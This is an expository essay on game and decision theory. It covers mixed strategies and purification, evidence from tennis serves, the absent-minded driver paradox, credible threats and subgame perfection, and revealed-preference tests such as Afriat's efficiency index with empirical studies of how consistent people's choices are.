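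Suppose instead that Ann shows heads with probability q, independently in each round. If Bob shows heads, her expected payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. If he shows tails, it is 1 − 2q. One of these is negative unless q = 1/2, when both are 0. Ann can therefore guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by tossing a fair coin, even if Bob knows her method. She can't guarantee more than that, because Bob can also toss a fair coin, which holds her expected payoff to 0 whatever she does.

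A *mixed strategy* gives each option a probability, and a *pure strategy* picks one definite option. When Ann and Bob both toss fair coins, neither can gain by switching strategies, so their strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*. Ann is not state-consistent, since she shows heads in one round and tails in the next when nothing else has changed. A shopper who always takes the left of two identical soup cans loses nothing, but if Ann always showed heads, she would lose a penny a round once Bob noticed.

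But if Bob is tossing a fair coin, heads, tails and every mixture of the two are worth 0 to her, so it is unclear why she should bother to get the probabilities right.

### Randomness as someone else's ignorance

In 1973, John Harsanyi gave an answer that game theorists call *purification*. He assumed that each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways the other can't see. For example, suppose that in each round Ann gets a private bonus for showing heads, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.1 pennies, and Bob gets a similar bonus, independent of hers.

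Ann and Bob now each show heads if their own bonus is large enough. In equilibrium her cut-off is about 0.049 pennies and his is about 0.051, so she shows heads 51.3 per cent of the time and he does so 48.8 per cent of the time. Because Bob shows heads slightly less than half the time, before the bonus heads costs Ann about 0.024 pennies on average and tails earns her about 0.024. A bonus of 0.049 makes up the difference, so she is indifferent at her cut-off and has a strict preference at any other bonus.

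Ann no longer tosses a coin. If we include the bonus in her state, she always makes the same choice in the same state, and she has a reason for it. Bob can't see the bonus, so to him her choice still looks almost exactly like a fair coin toss. As the bonuses shrink towards zero, the probability of each choice approaches one half. Harsanyi proved that in nearly all games, small private differences of this kind can reproduce the mixed equilibria as closely as we like.

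Robert Aumann, who raised the problem of state-dependent utility with Savage, instead interpreted mixed strategies as players' beliefs about each other, so nobody needs to randomise. Ann may have settled on heads, while "half heads, half tails" describes what Bob believes about her. Equilibrium is then a condition on beliefs. If each player thinks the other is equally likely to show heads or tails, neither has a reason to change their choice.

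This account assumes less about the players than Harsanyi's, but it doesn't explain where Bob's uncertainty comes from, and that uncertainty won't last if Ann shows heads fifty times in a row. To keep him guessing, something he can't see has to vary from round to round, such as a coin, a private bonus or Ann's mood. Both accounts are compatible with state-consistency, provided that this hidden factor is part of Ann's state. Bob can exploit her only if he can work out what it is.

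### Serving at tennis

Serving in tennis resembles matching pennies. The server hits the ball to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver does better by guessing correctly. In equilibrium, the server must win equally often with either serve. If serving left won more points, the server would do better to serve left every time, and the receiver would soon learn to expect it. The server doesn't have to use the two directions equally often, since the receiver may be weaker on one side.

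*Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) tested whether top professionals win points equally often when they serve left and when they serve right, as minimax play predicts. It covered ten matches and treated each server on each side of the court in each match as a separate game, for a total of 40. The two win rates differed significantly at the 5 per cent level in only one game, when chance alone would produce about two. In that game, at the 1995 US Open, Pete Sampras won 61 per cent of points when he served left and 85 per cent when he served right.

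But some of these games provided very little evidence. At Wimbledon in 1974, Ken Rosewall served left 70 times and right only five times from one side of the court. He won 71 per cent of the points when he served left and 60 per cent when he served right, but five serves were too few to show whether the difference was real. The players also failed the test that each serve should be independent of the last, because they switched direction too often, as people usually do when they try to be random. Walker and Wooders found much larger departures from randomness when they applied the same tests to laboratory experiments.

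In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) used far more data than earlier researchers, with nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches. They had to develop a new test because the earlier ones aren't valid for such large samples. They found that men's win rates were very close to the theory's predictions and women's somewhat less so, and that higher-ranked players came closer than lower-ranked ones.

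Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, reached a different conclusion. For most of the elite players they studied, they rejected the hypothesis that all serve directions were equally good. They counted serves at the receiver's body as a third direction, and let the chance of success depend on the score and on the directions of the server's two previous first serves. Previous serves may matter because a player may hit a serve better after just hitting it, or the receiver may return it better.

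They then calculated how each player should serve if the receiver's behaviour stayed the same. By their estimate, Rafael Nadal could raise his chance of winning a game from 71 to 91.5 per cent when serving to Novak Djokovic. Such a large gain is possible because a game consists of several points. If a player's chance of winning each point rises from 50 to 55 per cent, the chance of winning the game rises from 50 to 62.3 per cent.

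Nadal couldn't expect to keep a gain of that size. Anderson and colleagues point out that the improved strategy is pure, so the receiver would eventually learn it. Choosing the best of many uncertain estimates also tends to exaggerate the benefit. Anderson and colleagues allowed for this by repeating the calculation with other values that were plausible given their data, and still found gains. They also found mixed strategies that would improve on the players' own and be harder for a receiver to detect. So the best players are hard to predict, but they probably don't mix in quite the way equilibrium requires.

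Their model also casts doubt on what Walker and Wooders concluded from the frequent switching. If earlier serves affect how well the next one works, they belong in the state, and even a player in perfect equilibrium may serve in a pattern. A server can therefore seem to randomise badly when the observer leaves earlier serves out of the state, just as a starling can seem inconsistent when the observer ignores how well fed it is.

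### The absent-minded driver

An agent can also have a reason to randomise when nobody is trying to predict its choices. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. He lives off the second exit on the highway, and getting home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he is so absent-minded that when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

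If his rule is to exit, he gets 0, and if his rule is to continue, he gets 1. To get home, he would have to continue at one exit and leave at the next. But no rule that always gives the same choice in the same state can make him do both, because as far as he can tell, he is in the same state each time.

Now let him continue with probability p at each exit. He leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and ends up at the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

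0(1 − p) + 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff reaches its maximum of 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Randomising therefore gives him a third more than the best fixed choice. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would give him 1.25. He has to randomise separately at each exit, because if he tossed a coin once in the bar to decide what to do at both, he would get the average of 0 and 1, which is 0.5.

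The mathematician John Isbell showed in 1957 why forgetting makes this difference, and Piccione and Rubinstein give a proof. Suppose an agent never meets two situations in one run that it can't tell apart. If we hold its other choices fixed, its expected payoff from randomising at any point is an average of the expected payoffs of the options there. That average can't be higher than the best option's payoff, so the agent does at least as well by always taking the best option. Repeating this at every point turns any randomised plan into a fixed one that is at least as good.

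The driver may use the same p twice on one trip, so his payoff includes a p² term and isn't a simple average of this kind. With that term, the payoff can be highest at a p between 0 and 1. An agent in a Markov decision process also returns to the same state, but the same option is best there each time. The driver can't tell his two visits apart, even though a different choice is best at each.

According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done never does strictly better by randomising, even if it can't fully observe its situation. A forgetful agent doesn't always need to randomise either. Isbell thought of such an agent as an organisation whose members act at different times and share the same interests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that a fixed plan is enough for these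 teams, as long as no run passes twice through situations the decision-maker can't distinguish. The driver is like an organisation that has to send the same instruction to two employees, one at each exit.

### What should he do when he reaches an exit?

Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon his plan as soon as he starts to carry it out. Suppose first that he can't randomise, so he plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, since he will pass both. Leaving now is then worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the motel is worth. But he has learned nothing, because he always knew he would reach an exit. If this reasoning would make him leave, he would have left at the first exit, so this must be the first exit and he should continue.

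Randomising doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose he makes the trip nine times and continues with probability 2/3. On average, he leaves at the first exit on three trips, gets home on two and reaches the motel on four. He arrives at the first exit nine times and at the second six times, so when he is at an exit he should think that the chance it is the first is 9/15, or 3/5. If he now chooses a new p for this exit and for any exit still to come, his expected payoff is

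(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p).

This is highest at p = 1/3, so he wants to leave twice as often as he planned. If he keeps revising, his beliefs change too, since a driver who leaves more often is less likely to reach the second exit. His choice and his beliefs agree only at p = 4/9, which gives him an average of about 1.19 per trip, less than the 4/3 from his original plan.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no inconsistency. At an exit, the driver can decide only what to do there, although he knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other exit. He should therefore treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed and ask which option is better here.

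Suppose that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Leaving now gets him 4 if this is the second exit, so leaving is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues, he gets 1 if this is the second exit. If it is the first, he will get 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, for an average of 2. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5 as well, and he has no reason to depart from his plan. This is true only when the probability is 2/3, because if he were more likely to continue at the other exit, he would do better to leave at this one, and if he were less likely, he would do better to continue.

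These values of 8/5 look suspicious because they are higher than the 4/3 he expected in the bar. Joseph Halpern and Adam Grove pointed out that the driver would accept 4/3 to cancel the trip before he left but refuse the same offer at an exit. The nine trips have a total payoff of 12, or 4/3 per trip. The extra value comes from averaging over the 15 times he is at an exit instead, which counts twice every trip that continues past the first exit. Those trips have higher payoffs, so the average rises to 24/15 = 8/5, even though he is paid only once per trip.

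Perhaps he should count trips instead of visits when he forms his belief, although this can lose him money. Six of the nine trips include both exits, and if he splits each of these equally between the two, the chance that he is at the first exit becomes 2/3. Aumann and colleagues' reply then fails, because continuing is worth 5/3 and leaving only 4/3. Now suppose that at every exit someone offers him a bet that pays him $1 if he is at the first exit and costs him $1.75 if he is at the second. With a belief of 2/3 he will accept every time, and over nine trips he will win $9 and lose $10.50. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a similar bet but don't claim to know which way of counting is right.

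*The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) also disputes the rest of the reply. It asks why the driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off, with no bearing on what he will do at the next exit, when his circumstances there will be identical. It also presents the paradox as strongest when he has no way to randomise, because Aumann and colleagues' test then has no solution. If he always continues at the other exit, leaving here is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1, so he should leave. If he always leaves at the other exit, this must be the first, where continuing is worth 4 and leaving is worth 0, so he should continue. The test therefore rejects both plans, even though a plan to continue is worth 1 and a plan to leave is worth 0.

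Wei Dai's online essay, also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why the driver shouldn't just remember the plan he made in the bar, or work it out again, and follow it. Dai notes that in some problems a choice passes Aumann and colleagues' test without being the best plan. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* also constructs a case in which the best plan fails the test, but this requires a more unusual kind of uncertainty, in which the agent's situations don't divide neatly into groups whose members it can't tell apart.

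Following the plan seems to be the right advice. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves call it "obviously the normative rule of behavior", and nobody disputes that a probability of 2/3 gives the highest average payoff. The disagreement is about whether a driver who reconsiders his options at the exit can reach the same answer. If he has a coin or a die, planning ahead and reconsidering at the exit both lead him to randomise, but with different probabilities.

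### Two situations that look the same

The driver makes at most two choices, but *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example in which the same problem goes on for ever. The agent can't tell two situations apart, and a different option is right in each. The right option gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the other situation, while the wrong option gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent where it is.

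Suppose the keeper hides food behind one of two flaps. If the animal pushes the correct flap, it gets the food, and the keeper hides the next piece behind the other flap. If it pushes the wrong flap, it gets an unpleasant puff of air, and the food stays where it is. An animal that always pushes the left flap finds food at most once. After that, the food stays behind the right flap and every push earns a puff of air, so if each puff scores −1, the animal's long-run average score is −1.

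Now let the animal push left with probability q each time. When the food is on the left, it moves to the right with probability q, and when it is on the right, it moves back with probability 1 − q. In the long run, the food is therefore on the left for a share 1 − q of the time and on the right for a share q. The animal is correct with probability

(1 − q)q + q(1 − q) = 2q(1 − q),

and its average payoff is 4q(1 − q) − 1. This is −1 if q is 0 or 1, and it is highest at q = 1/2, where it is 0.

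Tossing a fair coin is thus the best the animal can do without memory, but the animal is still wrong half the time. With one bit of memory, enough to remember which flap it pushed last, it can do much better by always pushing the other one. It then makes at most one mistake, on its first attempt, and earns 1 every time after that.

| Rule | Long-run average | Same choice when the flaps look the same? | Same choice when its last push is also the same? |
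|---|---|---|---|
| Always push left | −1 | yes | yes |
| Toss a fair coin | 0 | no | no |
| Push the other flap | 1 | no | yes |

Singh and colleagues used discounted totals instead of averages, which gives early rewards more weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, the animal that always pushes left gets 1 − 9 = −8 even if its first push is correct. The one that alternates gets −1 + 9 = 8 even if its first push is wrong. The coin toss still has an expected total of 0. It beats the best result from a fixed choice only if the discount factor is above 1/2, because at lower values a success on the first push outweighs all the later failures.

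They also showed that when situations look alike, there may be no policy that is best from every state, as there is in a Markov decision process. Suppose an animal enters the same grey room from either a red room or a blue one, and finds food on the left if it came from the red room and on the right if it came from the blue. If it can't remember where it came from, pushing left more often makes the red room a better place to start and the blue room a worse one, so no single probability of pushing left is best for both. If it remembers the colour, there is no conflict, because it can push left after the red room and right after the blue.

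### Whose description of the state?

An observer who sees where the food is might include its location in the state. The rule "push left when the food is on the left, and right when it is on the right" is then state-consistent and earns 1 every time. The rule "continue at the first exit and leave at the second" is also state-consistent and gets the driver home, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know which exit he is at. So a description with the Markov property can show what an agent ought to do only if the agent can tell the states apart.

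At the other extreme, the state includes only what the agent can perceive at the moment. State-consistency then loses the driver a third of a point per trip, and the animal gets a whole point less per push than it would by tossing a coin. Adding memory to the state removes this loss for the animal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) describes absent-mindedness as having only one memory state. The driver in that paper cares only about leaving at the second exit, so he does best to leave at each exit with probability 1/2, which gets him home one time in four. With a second memory state, for "I have passed an exit", he would get home every time.

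We could also put the result of the driver's randomising into his state. Suppose he checks his watch at each exit and leaves if it is less than 20 seconds past the minute. If his driving time varies enough, he leaves one time in three at each exit, which is the best he can do. Anyone who knows what the watch showed can predict his choice, so he is state-consistent in the same way as Harsanyi's players. But he learns nothing from the seconds about where he is or what either option is worth, so Salant and Rubinstein would count them as a frame. If we leave them out of the state, however, the driver's best rule looks inconsistent.

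If the keeper leaves the last push out of the state, the animal that alternates looks as inconsistent as the one that tosses a coin. The keeper can distinguish them by the order of their pushes, because the alternating animal never pushes the same flap twice in a row and the coin-tossing animal does so about half the time.

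## Does an agent have to choose well in every state?

A choice rule gives a choice for every state, including states the agent never enters. Suppose the vole from the earlier example has 5 units of energy and two hours of daylight left. It stays under cover for both hours, reaches dusk with 3 units and can expect 10 offspring, the most any vole in the example can expect. Now suppose one entry in its rule is different, so that with 3 units and one hour left it would stay in and starve instead of going out. In that state, the change reduces its expected number of offspring from 8 to 0. But a vole that starts with 5 units never enters that state, so it can still expect 10.

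We can therefore claim two different things for a policy π: that it is best from the starting state s₀, or that it is best from every state. Let V^π(s) be the value of following π from s, and V*(s) the highest value any policy can get from s. The first claim is that V^π(s₀) = V*(s₀), and the second is that V^π(s) = V*(s) for every s. The amount by which π falls short from the start is

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ P(sₜ = s)[V*(s) − Q(s, π(s))].

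Here P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in s at step t, and Q(s, x), as before, is the value of taking x and then following a best policy. Each bracket is the agent's loss from its choice in s. This loss is never negative, so the total is zero only if the loss is zero in every state the agent has some chance of reaching. A bad choice in any other state adds nothing to the total, because the probability of being in that state is 0.

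If the vole has even a small chance of reaching the state, its rule is no longer best from the start. For example, if cold weather leaves it with 3 units in the last hour one time in a thousand, the altered entry lowers its average number of offspring by 0.008.

An agent acting alone can choose well in every state without sacrificing anything, at least in a finite Markov decision process, where some policy is best from every state. When other agents are involved, though, an agent can benefit from having a plan that would be a mistake to carry out if anyone tested it.

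### A threat that nobody tests

Suppose a baker owns the only bakery in town, and a rival is deciding whether to open another. If she opens, he can share the trade with her or start a price war. The payoffs below come from an example in Hillas and Kohlberg's *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*.

| What happens | Rival gets | Baker gets |
|---|---|---|
| She stays out | 2 | 5 |
| She opens and he shares the trade | 4 | 1 |
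| She opens and he fights | 0 | 0 |

The baker says that he would fight. If the rival thinks he will fight with probability f, opening is worth 4(1 − f) to her, which is at most 2 when f is at least one half. So she stays out, and he gets 5. His plan to fight and her plan to stay out form a Nash equilibrium, because each plan maximises its owner's payoff given the other. But if she did open, he would get 0 by fighting and 1 by sharing.

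If she opened anyway with probability ε, the plan to share would be better for him by exactly ε, so the two plans are equally good only when ε is 0. In a second equilibrium, she opens and he shares the trade.

In 1965, the game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed a way to rule out the first equilibrium. A *subgame* is a part of the game that we could treat as a separate game, such as the part that begins when the rival opens her shop. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if the players' plans also form an equilibrium in every subgame, even those that are never played. To find such an equilibrium, we start at the end and work backwards. Once the rival has opened, the baker does best to share. She can foresee this, so she opens. The encyclopedia entry *Subgame Perfection* calls the baker's plan to fight an incredible threat, because carrying it out wouldn't be in his interest. According to Econlib,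 the economist Aaron Director had made a similar argument in 1953.

Subgame perfection doesn't rule out every threat of this kind. Hillas and Kohlberg vary the example so that the rival can enter in two ways. She can open a small shop, worth 4 to her if he shares the trade, or a large one, worth 5, and he has to respond without knowing which she chose. He still gets 1 by sharing and 0 by fighting in either case. Because he can't tell which shop he is facing, no subgame begins with his choice, so the definition doesn't exclude his threat. Selten conceded the general point in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, where he called his earlier use of the word "perfect" premature. His new definition requires each choice to remain best when every player has a small chance of making a mistake at every point. Every part of the game then has some chance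 of being reached, so a bad plan for any part lowers the player's expected payoff.

*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) sets out a related requirement, that a player's plan be *sequentially rational*. Each decision must be part of a best plan for the rest of the game, given what the player believes at that point about how the game has gone so far. Suppose that fighting a small shop would give the baker 2, while fighting a large one would still give him 0. He should then fight if he thinks the shop is more likely than not to be small. But if the rival was certain to stay out, the usual rule for updating beliefs gives the probability that a new shop is small as 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

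Kreps and Wilson therefore make beliefs part of the equilibrium. They allow only beliefs that are the limit of those we would calculate if every move had a positive probability and the probabilities of the unintended moves shrank towards zero. If the rival is equally likely to open either shop by mistake, the baker should believe there is a one in two chance that the shop is small. If she is nine times as likely to open the large one by mistake, he should believe the chance is one in ten.

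### Should rationality cover states that never occur?

One reason to say yes is that other people act on what they think we would do. The baker's profit depends on a choice he never makes, and a rival who works out what he would really do won't be deterred by what he says. Another reason is that plans go wrong, and an agent that has chosen well only for the states it expects to reach has no sensible choice ready when an accident takes it to a different one.

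The baker can make a credible threat to fight without choosing badly in the unreached state. He might reply that the bad choice makes him richer, since he gets 5 if everyone knows he would fight and 1 if everyone knows he would share. But suppose he signs a contract that costs him 2 if he ever shares the trade. If the rival then opened, sharing would give him −1 and fighting 0, so fighting would be his best choice and his threat would be credible. An uncontrollable temper that everyone knew about would deter her just as well. Having the temper would make him better off, although if she opened anyway, fighting would still leave him worse off than sharing.

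He might also have a reputation to protect. Selten applied his reasoning to a firm with shops in many towns and a possible rival in each. In the last town, the firm gains nothing by fighting, so it shares the market there whatever has happened before. Fighting in the second-last town therefore can't deter the last rival, and by the same argument the firm never fights in any town. The economist Robert Rosenthal, in a paper he revised in 1980, argued that each player should instead treat such a game as a decision problem, assigning subjective probabilities to every later choice and then working backwards. On this view, the baker in the second-last town may have a good reason to fight. He loses 1 now by fighting, but gains 4 in the next town if it keeps the rival out. Fighting is therefore worthwhile if he thinks it raises the chance that she stays out by more than 25 percentage points.

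Philip Reny, Kaushik Basu and Ken Binmore have raised a deeper objection to working backwards. The method assumes that everyone will behave rationally from each point onwards, but some points can arise only if somebody has already behaved irrationally. In another of Hillas and Kohlberg's examples, Ann can end the game at once, which gives her and Bob 3 each. If she passes, Bob can end it with 1 each or let her move again, in which case she chooses between 2 each and 0 each. Ann can't get more than 2 by passing, so if Bob gets a turn, she has already given up at least 1, and he may well doubt that she would take 2 over 0. He does better to end the game unless he thinks she is at least 50 per cent likely to take the 2.

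Hillas and Kohlberg answer that this hardly matters here, because a rational Ann ends the game at once whatever Bob would do. The objection is harder to dismiss when a move is irrational only because of what would follow it. For such cases they propose a test, which is to suppose that the unexpected move happens and work out how rational players could continue. If every reasonable continuation makes the move worthwhile, it wasn't irrational, and we should reject the equilibrium that excluded it. The baker's threat fails this test, because he would share the trade if the rival opened, and she would be glad she had.

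The objection also concerns what players should expect from each other. It gives Bob a reason to doubt Ann, but it doesn't justify the baker's plan to fight. He moves last and gets more by sharing than by fighting, whether his rival opened her shop through good judgement or stupidity. His plan therefore seems to be a defect in his choice rule. But if his rival never opens and we judge only his behaviour, we have no grounds to criticise him.

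### What one starting point can show

As long as the rival stays out, the baker's accounts look the same whether he would fight or share, so an observer can't tell which he would do. Anyone who tries to learn what an agent values by watching it start repeatedly from one state has the same problem.

The three-state machine moves from A to B, B to C and C to A, although it could stay where it is at any step. If it starts in A and runs for 100 steps, it completes 33 full cycles and finishes in B. Suppose only the final state has any value, with B worth 1 and the other two states worth 0. Then the machine's policy is optimal from A, despite the cycling, because no policy can do better than finishing in B.

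If a deterministic process has a single starting state and at least two final states, and values depend only on the final state, then any policy is optimal from the starting state for some choice of values. We can give the value 1 to the final state the agent reaches and 0 to the others. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem in *A simple toy coherence theorem* could rule out policies only because it counted choices from every state.

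Suppose the keeper also starts the machine in B. After 100 steps it finishes in C, although it could have finished in B. When it started in A, it finished in B, although it could have finished in C. B and C must therefore have equal values, but A can still be worth less. If the keeper also starts the machine in C, it finishes in A, so all three values must be equal. We therefore need all three starting states to show that no useful assignment of values explains what the machine does.

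Chance can have the same effect as the keeper. If a gust of wind might put the machine in any of the three states just before its last step, a policy that is best from the start has to be best from each of them, so the three values must again be equal.

### Afriat's theorem

Even when an observer can see an agent choose from many menus, the agent will rarely pass an exact test every time. Economists have therefore tried to measure how far people are from passing, usually by studying what shoppers buy.

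Suppose a shopper buys the bundle xₜ on occasion t. If another bundle xₛ would have cost no more at that occasion's prices, her purchase is evidence that she likes xₜ at least as much as xₛ. If xₛ would have cost less, it is evidence that she prefers xₜ, because she could have bought xₛ and something extra. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out loops in this evidence. If a chain of purchases is evidence that she likes xₜ at least as much as xₛ, no purchase may be evidence that she prefers xₛ to xₜ.

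In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that, for any finite record of purchases, three conditions are equivalent:

- There is a utility function that never ranks an affordable bundle above the one she bought, and for which every bundle has a better one close by.
- The record satisfies GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜpₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of occasions s and t.

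The requirement of a better bundle close by excludes a function that gives every bundle the same utility. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, give a proof. The step from the third condition to the first is short, because we can build the utility function directly:

U(x) = the smallest, over all t, of uₜ + λₜpₜ·(x − xₜ).

At a purchased bundle xₛ, the term for occasion s is uₛ, and the inequalities ensure that no other term is lower, so U(xₛ) = uₛ. For any bundle she could have afforded on that occasion, the same term is at most uₛ, so the bundle's utility is no higher than uₛ. This function also increases with every good, so no one could tell from the record that a shopper sometimes wants less.

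GARP doesn't require state-consistency. If the shopper has the same money and faces the same prices in two different weeks but buys different bundles, the bundles cost the same, so the theorem allows us to treat her as indifferent between them. GARP is stricter than state-consistency in another way, because one utility function has to fit all her choices, even if she was hungry on some occasions and thirsty on others.

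### Measuring how far someone falls short

Suppose nuts cost 1 and melons cost 2 one week, and the shopper buys 2 bags of nuts and 4 melons. The next week nuts cost 2 and melons cost 1, and she buys 4 bags of nuts and 2 melons. She spends 10 each time, but each week the other week's bundle would have cost only 4 + 4 = 8. Each purchase suggests that she prefers that week's bundle to the other, so she violates GARP.

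Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* measures how much we would have to shrink her budgets to remove the conflict. For a number e between 0 and 1, a bundle counts as affordable on occasion t only if it costs no more than e times what she spent. With e = 0.9, her budget is 9 each week, and both unchosen bundles are still affordable. The conflict disappears once e falls to 0.8, because each unchosen bundle then costs exactly as much as the reduced budget and her choices no longer reveal a strict preference either way. Her index is therefore 0.8. A shopper who satisfies GARP has an index of 1, although *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can also be 1 when GARP fails, if one of the comparisons involves two bundles that cost the same.

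She could have saved at least 20 per cent in one of the two weeks, but not necessarily 20 per cent of her total spending. Take any utility function that rises with the amount of each food. If it ranks the second bundle at least as high as the first, she could have spent 8 in the first week and been just as well off. If it ranks the first bundle higher, she could have saved at least 2 in the second week. Under some utility functions, her first purchase was fully efficient and she could have saved only slightly more than 20 per cent on the second, or about a tenth of her total spending. Polisson and Quah defend the index on these terms. If the index is 0.8, every utility function implies that the consumer could have saved at least 20 per cent on some occasion, but under some function the possible saving is never more than marginally above 20 per cent.

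*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) objects to the looser statements about waste common in applied work. It also shows that the index can miss large differences between people. In its example, Alice and Bob each have two sets of tastes and shop ten times. Alice uses one set nine times and the other once, while Bob alternates. Bob's tastes are far less stable, yet both have an index of 0.8, because the index depends on the worst conflict in the record, not on how often conflicts occur.

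The Houtman–Maks index does distinguish Alice from Bob. It is the largest share of a person's choices that fit a single utility function. If we remove Alice's one unusual purchase, the rest are consistent, so she scores 0.9. Each of Bob's odd-numbered purchases conflicts with each of his even-numbered ones, so we have to remove half of his purchases and he scores 0.5.

### What people score

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) measured the index in Dutch adults. Their 2013 working paper reports that 1,182 people each made 25 choices online. In each choice, they divided money between two accounts with different prices, and a random draw decided which account would pay out. The average index was 0.881. In an earlier laboratory experiment at Berkeley, 93 students and staff averaged 0.954 over 50 such choices, and 60 of them scored above 0.95.

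Younger people scored about 5 points higher on average than older people, on a scale where perfect consistency is 100, and high earners scored about 3 points higher than low earners. In their main analysis of 517 households, Choi and colleagues found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18 per cent more household wealth (p = 0.017), after controlling for income, education and other characteristics. Further controls, including income in earlier years, barely changed the result. They concluded that the experiment measures a decision-making ability that matters in many areas of life.

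Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, give a reason to doubt that the ability is so general. They gave a similar task to 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain and compared the results with two years of the customers' meat and vegetable purchases. Consistency in the experiment did not correlate with consistency in the shop on any of the four indices they used. In a second experiment, 302 customers made choices about risk, food and sharing money, and their consistency scores on the three tasks were moderately correlated.

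The shopping record is harder to interpret, because a customer's state can change a lot in 24 months. Chen and colleagues found that consistency in the shop varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. Someone who wants more stew in winter may get a low score without making a mistake. If so, the lack of a correlation is better evidence of how the index treats changing needs than of whether good decision-makers in the laboratory also shop well.

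### How hard is the test?

A high score means little if almost anyone would get one. Suppose someone with 10 to spend each week picks a point at random on each of the two budget lines in the nuts and melons example. Her first-week bundle would cost less than 10 at the second week's prices only if it has more than 10/3 melons, which happens one time in three. Her second-week bundle would cost less than 10 at the first week's prices only if it has more than 10/3 bags of nuts, which also happens one time in three. She violates GARP only if both happen, so she passes eight times in nine even though she has no preferences.

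The test is harder to pass when we observe more choices. If she shops for ten weeks at each set of prices, she passes only if none of the first ten bundles, or none of the second ten, falls in the part of the line that can cause a conflict. The probability that she passes is 1 − [1 − (2/3)¹⁰]², or about 3 per cent.

Adding goods has the opposite effect. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with two budgets in which 82 per cent of the possible choices satisfy GARP when there are two goods, and 95 per cent when there are three. They prove that for a fixed number of purchases, the share approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as goods are added, provided that relative prices stay within fixed limits and keep varying enough. To violate GARP, a shopper must, on at least one occasion, concentrate her spending on goods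 with low relative prices. With hundreds of goods, nearly every possible way of dividing a budget spreads it too thinly for that. A full record of someone's grocery purchases may therefore satisfy GARP no matter how she chose them.

Researchers have long used random choice as a benchmark. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the idea to Gary Becker, who considered consumers choosing randomly on their budget lines in 1962, and to Stephen Bronars, who in 1987 worked out how often a test would detect such choices. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) applies Bronars's method to a survey with 19 constrained choices per person, comparing each person's answers with 100 sets of random ones. None of the random sets was perfectly consistent. On average, about 15 of a person's 19 real answers fitted a single utility function of the kind under study.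 To tell whether 15 is a good score, we also need to know how many of the random answers would typically fit.

Passing even a difficult test doesn't show that the agent is maximising anything sensible. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, someone who put everything into the first account every time would have an index of 1. Since the accounts were equally likely to pay out, this person would often pay more than necessary for the same chance of the same prize. The researchers call consistency "necessary, but not sufficient" for good decisions, and they added a test for this mistake. They gave each choice a mirror image, with the two prices swapped and the two amounts swapped, and calculated the index for the real and mirrored choices together.

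The two weeks of nuts and melons happen to be mirror images of each other. If the goods were accounts, someone who bought 2 units at a price of 1 and 4 at a price of 2 would have an index of 1 for that choice alone and 0.8 once we added its mirror image. Adding mirror images lowered the Dutch sample's average from 0.881 to 0.733. Echenique, Imai and Saito similarly found in *Decision Making under Uncertainty* that most people's choices in their experiments fitted some utility function but not Savage's theory of subjective expected utility.

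The same gap would matter to anyone who used the index as a target. *Revealed Rationality* suggests training a model by varying prices and income, calculating the index of its choices, and penalising any difference between the index and 1. A model that put everything into the first account at every price would receive no penalty.
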